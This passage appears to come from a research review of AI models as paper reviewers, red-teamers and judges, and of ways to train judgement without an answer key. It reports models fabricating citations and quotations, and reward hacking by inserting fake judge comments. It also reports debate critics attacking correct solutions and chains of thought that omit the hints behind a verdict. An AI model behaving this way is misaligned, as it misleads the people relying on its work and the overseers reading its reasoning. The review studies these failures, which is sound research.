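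By these estimates, o3's reports contain about 3.4 false alarms per paper, nearly four times as many as the GPT-5 checker's. The two figures aren't comparable, because the GPT-5 checker counts small slips, which are easy to identify correctly, and has a second pass to remove false alarms. The o3 estimate also depends heavily on the judges. With Gemini as the only judge, o3's estimated precision would have been 55%, and no human expert checked which judge was right.

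### Newer models and better tools

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, all posted after the tested models' training data ended. The errors were of four types (mathematics, numbers, misreported citations and general issues such as contradictions) and ranged from subtle to blatant. The researchers ran three models with a one-sentence request for a referee report and again with 978 lines of detailed instructions. They also built their own system, Skepthical, which downloads the cited papers, checks equations with algebra software and runs code to check numbers. Some of the astrophysics results follow, as percentages of errors found.

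| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short request | 4.4 | 13.3 | 2.4 | 26.7 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long instructions | 11.1 | 57.8 | 45.2 | 35.6 | 37.3 |
| GPT-5.5, short request | 22.2 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 66.7 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 18.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 61.3 |
| Claude Code, long instructions | 26.7 | 91.1 | 71.4 | 55.6 | 61.0 |
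| Skepthical | 46.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 70.6 |

On the machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 with long instructions found 81.1% of the errors and Skepthical found 76.7%. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the clear errors they claimed to find in unaltered papers were false alarms. That would be much better than the 2025 figures, but model judges did most of the marking, and the researchers compared their marking with a human's on only one paper.

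Tools helped when they gave a model something it lacked. Claude Code, which can write and run programs, did best on numbers. Skepthical did best on astrophysics citations because it read the cited papers. It had no such lead on machine learning papers, probably because the models already knew that literature.

The wording of the request matters a lot for some models and hardly at all for others. Long instructions tripled Gemini's score but barely changed GPT-5.5's. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), asking two older open models to verify a manuscript rather than review it raised the share of errors they found from 12.1% to 22.2%. So a model that writes a bland review may be able to find more errors than the review suggests.

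Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) uses much more computation. It divides the paper into sections, spends more computation on the difficult ones, and then merges the reports, removing duplicates and any claims that a web search shows to be invented. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, explain why running a model many times isn't enough. If each run lists ten issues and has a 10% chance of including the critical error, ten independent runs produce about 100 issues to check and have only a 65% chance of including that error.

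In a single run, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of 29 proof and equation errors that had led to corrections or retractions. PAT found 26 of them, but it may have done better partly because it could search the web, where it could find retraction notices. Zhang and Abernethy gave their models no web access for that reason.

Google also offered PAT to authors before the deadlines of two computer science conferences. Of the 857 who answered a survey, over 90% found the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other thought it was mostly or entirely factual. Authors can tolerate more false alarms than other readers because they know their paper and can dismiss a wrong comment in seconds.

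### Faults in reasoning and method

Some errors are clear-cut but harder to find than a wrong sum, because the reader has to connect distant parts of a paper. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) tests OpenAIReview, a system that keeps a running summary as it reads. OpenAIReview found 10 to 18 percentage points more of the planted errors in claims, reasoning and experiments than a single prompt did. It found almost the same share of errors in mathematical symbols (47.3%, compared with 45.8% for the single prompt), which a model can usually detect from the surrounding lines.

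*ProReviewer* (2026) reports on a small model trained to review papers. The model found 27% of the errors planted in papers' findings, results or conclusions, compared with 21% for the best of the much larger models tested. It missed some claims that reversed cause and effect. It also identified some errors while reading but left them out of its final review.

Models can detect a familiar flaw in method. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) describes a published system for recognising the gestures of people in need of rescue. The system's near-perfect accuracy probably came from having data from the same people in both the training set and the test set. Every model tested identified this problem. This is a single case, and machine learning textbooks warn about the flaw, so the result may reflect what models have read more than how well they would judge an unfamiliar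 design.

### From errors to judgements

Two people can accept every calculation in an analysis and still disagree about whether anything is wrong with it. The tests above mostly exclude such disagreements. PAT doesn't give subjective assessments, and Zubeldia and colleagues didn't count points that were open to interpretation as false alarms. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but even a perfect score for finding errors would be weak evidence of how well a model judges these disputes.

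Models and human reviewers can agree that a claim is false but disagree about how serious the error is. The GPT-5 checker and the human reviewer both marked the claim about matrices as false, but the checker labelled the error minor and the human labelled it substantive. The human reviewers also disagreed with each other about which mistakes were substantive.

Such judgements can affect a cost estimate more than any arithmetic error. GiveWell, which researches charities and funds those it considers most cost-effective, has to make many of them.

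- *Is a causal assumption plausible?* The value of giving away bed nets depends on how many families would have got a net anyway.
- *How much weight does a study deserve?* GiveWell's estimate for bed nets relies on a review of 23 studies, 18 of them from before 2000. Since then, housing, mosquitoes and people's bedtimes have changed.
- *Does the estimate omit something important?* A charity that treats malnourished children may hire health workers away from other useful jobs. But its free treatment may also bring more families to clinics. GiveWell makes no adjustment because it doesn't know which effect is larger.

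An auditor who only reads the analysis can raise these questions, but often can't answer them. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* reports that its researchers investigated the question about nets by analysing survey data and talking to experts. They concluded that they had underestimated how many people would get nets without GiveWell's funding, and now think about 25–30% of children under five would use nets from other sources.

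METR found that AI agents have worse judgement than experts but excel at work that is easy to verify. This is another reason not to assume that the two skills go together.

### GiveWell's trial

GiveWell calls a deliberate search for weaknesses in its own work *red teaming*. In 2023, its human researchers did this for its four top charities and found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. According to Clark (2025), who announced the follow-up report, the researchers thought these findings could lead GiveWell to make $5–40 million in grants it wouldn't otherwise have made, and to no longer make a similar amount in other grants, out of about $325 million.

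Between May and September 2025, GiveWell tried red teaming with AI, which it describes in *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025). A model first compiled a 15- to 20-page overview of the academic literature. The same model or another one then read the overview and GiveWell's reports, came up with 20 to 30 criticisms, checked whether the reports already covered them, and kept the 15 or so that seemed most important. GiveWell's researchers decided which were worth pursuing.

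| Area | Worth pursuing | New to GiveWell |
|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | 4 | 1 |
| Treatment of malnutrition | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening and treatment | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccines | 2 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | 3 | 0 |
| Bed nets | 3 | 1 |

Each area took about 75 minutes of staff time, mostly to review the criticisms, and produced roughly one new point. That seems worthwhile for an organisation that has directed over $380 million to bed nets alone, but it is hard to be sure because GiveWell didn't test what its researchers would have found by reading for the same time.

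The 11 points that GiveWell already knew about are also encouraging, because they weren't in the material the model received. Some of the concerns it raised about monitoring seasonal malaria programmes matched ones a human team took several weeks to find. The models were most useful on subjects GiveWell had studied less, such as syphilis, and rarely found anything new about bed nets.

One of the new points was about malnutrition programmes, which weigh children when they are admitted, often when their weight is lowest, and again when they leave. Because weight fluctuates, some children would have gained weight without treatment. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and GiveWell agrees that this effect probably inflates its estimates.

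Suppose treatment costs $100 per child and the average child gains 1 kg, so the programme seems to cost $100 per kilogram gained. If children would have gained 0.2 kg without treatment, the true cost is $100 / 0.8 = $125 per kilogram. If they would have gained 0.5 kg, it is $200. A model can recognise the problem from the description of the programme, but choosing between these figures requires data on similar children who weren't treated. GiveWell found that the models often gave a figure, such as a 15–25% fall in cost-effectiveness, without a solid basis for it.

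The models also produced made-up evidence for reasonable concerns. One criticism was that free chlorine dispensers might make officials less willing to invest in piped water, and the supporting citation was to focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that apparently never took place. GiveWell still thinks the concern is worth investigating. A researcher could give it too much weight by trusting the citation, or wrongly dismiss it after finding that the citation was false.

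About 85% of the criticisms were unlikely to affect GiveWell's conclusions or rested on misunderstandings. By December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that the useful share had risen to about 30%, mainly because newer models invented less and understood its research better. *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem* attributes the weak criticisms to the single long prompt instead, and describes a six-stage system meant to produce better ones. GiveWell's researchers could test that claim by rating criticisms from both set-ups without knowing which set-up produced each one.

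GiveWell's researchers are the obvious people to rate the criticisms, since they know which data their estimates use. But they may be inclined to dismiss a criticism of an assumption they have relied on for years. They found 15% of the criticisms useful, and an outside expert might have picked a different set.

### Comparison with paid evaluators

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate papers in economics and other social sciences and publishes the results. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 Pro the same instructions and compared its ratings of 45 papers with the experts'. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the papers in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.

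| Criterion | Pairs of experts | GPT-5 Pro and the experts' average |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Methods | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Advancing knowledge | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Logic and communication | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Open science | −0.03 | 0.13 |
| Global relevance | 0.13 | 0.43 |

The comparison favours the model, because the average of about two experts' ratings is less erratic than one expert's ratings. After adjusting for this, Klotzbücher and colleagues put the model's overall figure at 0.44, almost the same as the figure between two experts. They conclude that the model's ratings are comparable to those of an additional expert.

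The model compares less favourably with the experts on ordinary correlation, which also takes account of how far apart the ratings are, than on rank correlation. Pairs of experts scored 0.57 and the model scored 0.34. The model's ratings differed most from the experts' on papers that people had rated very highly or very harshly, because it tended to give those papers more moderate ratings. A funder who mainly wants to identify the very good and very bad papers may therefore lose more by replacing an expert with the model than the rank correlations suggest.

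The "claims and evidence" criterion is probably the closest to an audit. It is also the only criterion on which the model did worse than a second expert even before the adjustment.

A model and an expert can also give a paper the same rating for different reasons. One might give it 60 because its sample is too small, and the other because its comparison group is unsuitable. Klotzbücher and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.2 Pro compare GPT-5 Pro's written criticisms with the experts'. On some papers, GPT-5 Pro's criticisms covered nearly all the experts' main concerns, while on others they missed important ones or included issues that no expert had mentioned. Counting matches doesn't show whether those extra issues were false alarms or real problems that the experts missed.

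The same uncertainty affects a tournament run by the economist Serafin Grundl, in which AI models reviewed empirical analyses by AI agents and human researchers. According to Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026), all the reviewers ranked two OpenAI agents first and second, Claude Code third and the humans last. One of the reviewers was the Claude model that came third, so simple favouritism can't explain the ranking. The AI analyses may have been better, or the reviewers may all have liked the way AI agents write up their work. Economists could help settle this by ranking the same analyses without knowing who wrote them.

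## Can judgement be trained where there is no answer key?

Training can raise models' scores on tasks without an answer key, but a higher score doesn't always mean better judgement. Developers can replace the key with a rubric, a trained model judge, a consistency check, expert ratings or a debate. Each of these can score the worse answer higher, and a model in training will learn to exploit such mistakes. Most of the experiments are in medicine, science, mathematics or code, so they give only indirect evidence about moral and political arguments.

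All five methods can use the same training step that DeepSeek used for mathematics. They differ in where the scores come from.

### Rewards from a rubric

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions. For each question, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote a list of criteria, usually seven or eight. It marked each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a mistake to avoid. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then judged 16 answers to the question. In the simplest version, it decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

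reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

An answer key amounts to a list of criteria with only one entry, "the final answer is correct". In the version that worked best, the judge reads the whole list and gives the answer one mark from 1 to 10.

The researchers tested the models on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of health questions that come with doctors' own criteria.

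| What supplied the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's mark, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that doctors wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Models trained with the best rubric scored 12 points higher on HealthBench than models trained with the plain judge. Some of this gain came from reference answers, which don't exist for contested questions, but even the rubric without a reference answer added eight points. However, HealthBench also scores answers with a rubric, so the models had been trained for this kind of test.

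The weights made surprisingly little difference. In a separate comparison, removing labels such as "essential" and "optional" raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Such a small effect may be acceptable in medicine, where a good answer mostly has to include the right facts. But people arguing about policy often disagree only about how much each consideration counts.

Rubrics can also supplement an answer key. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise bad steps in mathematical solutions, which a reward for the final answer alone would ignore.

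### A rubric for a short policy argument

Suppose the question is whether a town should make its buses free. Here are two invented answers.

> A: No. Fares bring in £2 million a year, and the same money would pay for buses until midnight. In the town's survey, most drivers said they don't take the bus because it stops at seven, and hardly any mentioned the fare. Later buses would take more cars off the road.

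> B: Free buses would help people on low incomes and could reduce car traffic. Another town has already tried them. However, the town would lose £2 million a year in fares. On balance, it should make its buses free.

The rubric below has six criteria, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a clear recommendation (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
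| States the cost in lost fares (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Considers car traffic (important) | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Considers people on low incomes (important) | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Mentions another town's experience (optional) | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids claiming that free buses cost nothing (pitfall) | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |

The weights add up to 4.6. Answer A gets 3.6 / 4.6 = 0.78 and answer B gets 4.6 / 4.6 = 1. If these were the only two answers in the group, B would have an advantage of +1 and A of −1, so training would make the model write more like B.

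But B gives no reason to think the benefits are worth £2 million. Changing its last sentence to "On balance, it should keep charging fares" would leave its score at 1. Answer A omits people on low incomes, which is a real fault, but it compares free buses with another use of the same money and gives evidence for preferring the other use.

Adding a criterion that the answer must explain why the benefits outweigh the costs may not fix this. The model could add "Helping people on low incomes matters more than money", and a lenient judge would probably accept it.

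### Higher scores and worse answers

A later paper from the same company, Scale AI, found both problems in practice. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a judge that misapplies the rubric from a rubric that leaves out something important.

To study the first problem, they trained a Qwen model with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-oss-120B as the judge. Three frontier models then checked the judge's decisions. With GPT-4o-mini on medical questions, the share of newly awarded credit that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of the mistakes, the judge accepted an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. In another sixth, it accepted a claim without the reason or qualification that the criterion required,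 which is how the extra sentence about low incomes would earn credit.

A stronger judge didn't solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model's answers before and after it was trained with that judge. The three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained about one point for completeness but lost about one for relevance, almost one for factual correctness and nearly three for conciseness.

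The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% went to checking whether claims were true or whether the answer avoided something. Rubric writers can easily list the points a good answer should include, but not all the ways an answer can mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this evidence is only correlational. Their judges without a rubric were also models, so doctors might have disagreed with them. But the same models made both comparisons and mostly reversed their verdicts, so at least one set of verdicts must be a poor guide to quality.

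Rubric training may still be useful. Even with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the HealthBench score rose for the first 200 steps, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. A developer who stopped at step 200 would have kept the whole gain, but knowing when to stop requires some other measure of quality.

Researchers have proposed several repairs in 2026.

- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so the model can't keep optimising for the same list.
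- *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to correct the rubric before training starts.
- *MetaRubric* (2026) revises it during training in response to the model's errors.
- *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups criteria that an answer must meet together.

The last of these looks most useful for arguments. If an answer earned credit for naming the cost of free buses only when it also gave a reason why the benefits are worth it, answer B couldn't get full marks with a list. Someone would still have to decide whether the reason was good.

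### Training the judge

Developers can also train the model that does the scoring. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Llama models to think before choosing the better of two answers. This requires knowing which answer is better, so the researchers constructed pairs with a known winner. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the losing answer had the wrong result. For 17,000 ordinary user requests, a model wrote a distorted version of the request, and its answer to that version became the losing answer. The judge got a reward of 1 for picking the intended winner and 0 otherwise.

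The table shows how often the judges picked the right answer on two tests. The right answer is the one a person preferred in the first test and the objectively correct one in the second.

| Model | Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Human preference | 56.4% | 60.3% |
| Llama 8B | Correctness | 54.7% | 59.2% |
| Llama 70B | Human preference | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| Llama 70B | Correctness | 65.7% | 72.9% |

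The larger model became much better at identifying correct answers but hardly any better at predicting what people prefer. There may have been little room to improve on preferences, since people disagree with each other, and DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model without this training, reached only 68.0% on them. Still, the improvement is largest where an answer key exists, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to use this method on contested questions.

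The training pairs may be part of the reason. The answer to a distorted request will often be off topic. For the question about free buses, it might be an essay on free parking. A judge can learn to reject that essay without learning anything about whether answer A is better than answer B.

A judge can also be rewarded for a correct verdict that it reached for a bad reason, and one that guesses will be right half the time. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the usual method rewards only the verdict and gives no direct guidance on which criteria to use or how to weigh them.

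### Rewards for consistency

Another approach is to reward a model for consistency. Judges often change their verdict when the two answers they are comparing are swapped, so Whitehouse and colleagues also tried rewarding the judge only if it picks the right answer in both orders. A judge that always chose the first answer would get half the available reward if each order counted separately, but none under this rule. The rule still requires knowing which answer is right, because it gives no reward to a judge that picks the wrong answer both times.

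Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, reward reasoning that a different model can use. They cut off a model's chain of thought partway through, give it to a smaller model to finish, and reward the first model if the smaller one reaches the correct answer. On AMC23, a set of competition mathematics problems, the most common of 64 sampled answers was correct for 67.5% of problems, compared with 61.7% after ordinary training on correct answers. This method also needs an answer key to tell whether the smaller model finished correctly. A similar test for arguments is still appealing, since a reader should be able to continue from clearly stated premises.

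A reward for logical consistency alone would need no answer key. It could penalise a model for the kind of contradictory probabilities that ACCoRD tests for. Neither of these experiments tries this on contested questions. One predictable failure is that a model could pass many such checks by giving every claim a probability of 50%. The probabilities of a claim and its opposite would add up to 100%, and the model would never rate two claims together as more likely than one of them alone. To prevent this, the developer would have to reward more informative answers, which requires knowing which of them are good.

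### Learning the raters' taste

Expert ratings are the most direct substitute for an answer key. A model could be trained to rate critiques from LMCA, the collection of expert-rated philosophical arguments, with a higher reward the closer its rating came to the expert's. It could then judge the critiques of another model that was learning to write them. Cooper and colleagues (2025) used the ratings to test models rather than train them, so their paper doesn't compare models before and after this kind of training.

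The choice of formula matters even if the ratings are perfect. Suppose every expert rating is 0 or 1 and a model can tell which in 80% of cases. If it also answers 0 or 1, its average squared error is 0.2. If it answers 0.17 or 0.83 instead, the error is

0.8 × 0.17² + 0.2 × 0.83² = 0.16

The error has fallen, but the model doesn't understand the arguments any better. Training on squared error would therefore teach a mediocre judge to be cautious. Rewarding it for ranking critiques in the right order avoids this problem.

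A more basic difficulty is that an expert's rating reflects the quality of the argument, the expert's taste and some mistakes, and a judge trained on the ratings is rewarded for matching all three. Suppose a rater likes concrete examples and adds 0.1 to the score of any critique that has one. The judge will match those ratings better if it learns to favour examples. A model trained by that judge will put an example in every critique, whether or not it helps. The same could happen with length, or with the recognisable style of the researchers' own critiques in LMCA.

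The amount of agreement between raters limits what a high score can show. Suppose two experts each pick the better of two critiques, and they agree 75% of the time. If each is right with probability p and their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.75

This gives a p of about 0.85, so a perfect judge would match either expert about 85% of the time. A judge that reliably matched one of them 90% of the time would have learned something about that expert as well as which critiques are better.

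Training a model to match one person's ratings can improve its judgement only up to a point. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would have a loss of about 0.126 against Emery Cooper's first ratings. If training brought a model's loss below that, the extra improvement would probably come from imitating her slips and preferences. GPT-5's loss was 0.206, so models still had room to improve before this became a problem.

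Using more raters averages out slips and individual tastes, but not the tastes that the raters share. If both experts above like concrete examples, they will agree more often, and the calculation will overestimate their accuracy.

### Are arguments less disputed than conclusions?

Cooper and colleagues reply that experts disagree less about an argument than about its conclusion, especially when they judge the argument in context. If so, there is less room for taste to affect the ratings.

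Their test on 52 critiques gives this some support. Before any discussion, each rater's average distance from the group's final ratings was between 0.081 and 0.127, below GPT-5's 0.169. After discussion, the raters' distances fell to between 0.058 and 0.069.

Raters can also agree about an argument's overall quality while disagreeing about the details. Four raters gave one critique of approval voting overall scores of 0.35, 0.35, 0.27 and 0.29, but their scores for its strength ranged from 0.55 to 0.94. Those who thought it stronger didn't necessarily think it attacked a more central claim. If a model is trained to predict each score separately, a lot of the training could therefore go towards differences that hardly affect the overall score.

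Some of the raters' disagreements show why context helps. One position in the dataset is that using IVF to select a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. One critique of it is that an act is wrong only if it makes a particular person worse off, and the selected child wouldn't otherwise have existed. Many people find that principle intuitive, but philosophers have raised serious objections to it. The raters had to decide how much to count those objections against the critique, and they didn't always agree. If the position had included the objections, the critique would have had to answer them, and the rating would have been easier.

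In other cases, judging the argument means judging its conclusion. If a position depends on the claim that God exists and a critique simply denies it, a rater can't judge the critique's strength without taking a side. Arguments that appeal to intuition raise a milder form of this problem, because people who share the intuition often already accept the conclusion. Cooper and colleagues found that this problem caused much less disagreement than differences in how raters interpreted the texts.

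The test's main weakness is that it has no matching measure of how much the raters disagreed about the conclusions, which they might also have agreed about fairly well. In a better test, philosophers with opposing views would each estimate the probability that the conclusion is true and rate every argument, before any discussion. If supporters and opponents of a conclusion gave its arguments similar ratings, a model could learn from those ratings without simply learning which side the raters were on.

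### Debate before a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two models to debate each other before a judge, with each model rewarded for convincing the judge. The judge can be a person or a weaker model, since a flaw should be easier to recognise once an opponent has pointed it out. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) says the proposal came with experiments in which debaters helped a limited judge classify images by revealing information about them.

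A debater can defeat this method with an argument too tangled to refute. Suppose its argument has forty steps, each with a 98% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that they are all right is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. The opponent may suspect that the conclusion is false but be unable to say which step is wrong, and a judge who checks any one step will probably find nothing wrong with it. Cooper and colleagues think this problem is at least as relevant in philosophy as elsewhere, which is partly why they rate critiques for clarity. Theorists have proposed prover-estimator debate to reduce the problem, but the experiments below use simpler formats.

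*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) provides some of the best current evidence on training. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge supplies the reward. The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic that attacked the solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes were for the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's 0.25. The researchers used the answer key to measure accuracy, but not to train the solver or the critic.

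| What supplied the reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak when debate was used. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, because the model learned tricks such as adding fake comments from the judge. By 60% of the way through training, it did this in almost every solution. Without an answer key, a developer would see the reward rising and wouldn't know that accuracy was falling.

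The critic also learned tricks. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate. It learned to attack correct solutions even when prompted to confirm them, because attacking them earned the reward. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its thinking, the critic often made up quotations from the solution.

A limit of 50 to 150 words per critique kept the critic under control. That would be a serious restriction in philosophy. The critique of approval voting that the four raters scored at around 0.3 is more than 200 words long, and it isn't even especially strong.

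Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a judge, without training either. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. In the comparison condition, the model that wrote the answer defended it without a critic to attack it. Adding a critic made the judge significantly better at telling right answers from wrong ones in three of the five pairs, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic had no measurable effect.

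The critic helped when it was better than the judge at identifying wrong answers and when the judge checked its claims instead of repeating them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because a critic that knows no more than the judge has little to add, and one that the judge believes without checking can mislead it. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns, however, that if the debaters become much more capable than the judge, training can start to reward sophisticated errors that the judge finds plausible.

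Elasky and colleagues found that letting the debaters reply to each other made no difference, while Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped when the judge was weak. These results may be compatible, since only Kenton and colleagues trained their debaters, and a rebuttal may be more useful against a critic that has learned to bluff.

Every problem in both experiments had a correct answer. Kenton and colleagues say the most important open question is whether the benefits extend to tasks without a correct answer, where a judge may find it harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one. On such tasks, developers also couldn't easily check whether the critic was better than the judge. One test would be to train one model with a critic and another without, have both write essays on questions like whether buses should be free, and ask experts to rate the essays without knowing which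 model wrote them. The experts' tastes would still affect the result, but neither model would have had the chance to learn them.

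## Can people rely on a model's verdict?

People can usually give some weight to a good reasoning model's verdict, but it is hard to tell how much. Training model judges to reason before they answer makes them harder to sway with irrelevant cues, but the reasoning they write may leave out what decided the verdict. Asking several models helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

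### Cues that change verdicts

When a model compares two essays on rent control, its verdict shouldn't change if someone swaps their order, pads the weaker one, or adds a claim that most readers preferred it. Researchers test models by making such changes and counting how many verdicts stay the same.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this with small Qwen3 models in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. The table shows how often the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, kept its verdict.

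| Change | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the two answers | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Saying that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Naming the author as, for example, ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Mentioning the author's gender, race or health | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Adding an irrelevant sentence | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Lengthening the worse answer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

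On average, every cue changed fewer verdicts with thinking on, though length still changed the most. But in both groups of chat questions, naming the author changed slightly more verdicts with thinking on than off. Thinking also made the model about ten points more accurate, so some cues may have had less effect because the model was better at identifying the right answer.

In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) compared two reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. In one experiment, they falsely told the models that most people preferred the worse answer. The table shows the models' average accuracy as judges across four sets of answers that people had compared.

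| Judge | Reasoning model? | Without the statement | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 71% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 70% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 74% | 37% |
| Llama 70B trained to imitate R1 | Yes | 68% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | No | 73% | 66% |

In Wang and colleagues' tests, the reasoning model R1 lost less accuracy to majority opinion than V3 did on all four sets. This doesn't support their claim that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to it. GPT-4o, which isn't trained to reason, lost the least, so the choice of model mattered more than whether it reasoned.

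The order of the answers also affected R1 less than V3. V3 was about 35 points more accurate when the better answer came second than when it came first, while for R1 the gap was 11 points. The results for cited authority are less clear. When a false expert endorsement accompanied a wrong answer to a factual question, R1's accuracy fell 11 points and V3's fell 22, but the accuracy of the Llama model trained to imitate R1 fell 20 points and that of the ordinary Llama fell 14. Small differences in these experiments mean little, because R1's accuracy on history questions, before anyone added a cue, was 82% in one experiment and 69% in another.

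Training on long chains of thought may also introduce a weakness. Inserting "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two answers made DeepSeek's reasoning models favour the second one. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models treat whatever follows such a phrase as a considered conclusion. DeepSeek's V3, which is not a reasoning model, showed a similar pattern, so reasoning training can't fully explain the effect.

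Judges respond differently to the length of an answer. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two Gemini models and Llama preferred longer answers even when the extra text was filler, Claude preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o had almost no preference. Newer judges aren't clearly better overall. Across twelve tests of this kind in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the median 2026 judge changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would produce, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

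Longer thinking is not a dependable solution either. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested four model families for general cognitive biases, with thinking limits of up to 8,192 tokens. No family's reasoning model was less biased than its ordinary counterpart, and no model's bias reliably fell as it thought for longer.

*Value Leakage* (2026) studies how a model's own values influence its answers. Its results are more encouraging, because a higher effort setting reduced that influence in two tasks. In its estimation questions, longer reasoning also went with less bias, but probably didn't cause the reduction. When a model's first estimate falls on the side its values disfavour, this seems to lead to both longer reasoning and a less biased answer.

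The benefit of warning a judge about these cues is easy to overestimate. When Wang and colleagues showed R1 five worked examples of ignoring majority opinion, its accuracy on one set rose from 50% to 75%, well above the 63% it scored with no majority statement. The other four models also finished above their original scores. However, the majority was always wrong in this test, so the examples may have taught the models to reject the majority's answer.

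### Reading the chain of thought

A judge's chain of thought sometimes shows that it picked an essay because most readers supposedly preferred it. Wang and colleagues read the reasoning models' chains and found that the models often began with their own assessment, then came to the statement about the majority and changed their criteria to fit it.

But ordinary reasoning training does not ensure that the chain will mention such an influence. The reward depends on the final answer, so a chain that praises the essay's structure receives the same reward as one that mentions the crowd if both end in the same verdict. The network can also use a cue in its internal calculations without producing any text about it.

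Anthropic measured this in 2025, in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. When the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one, Claude's chain of thought mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and R1's 39%.

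The hint experiment may make chains of thought look less informative than they are on hard problems, because a model can copy a suggested answer without writing out any reasoning. But a long calculation is difficult to do without writing down the steps. Comparing two essays may be closer to the hint experiment, because a model can form a preference without writing anything and then list plausible reasons for it.

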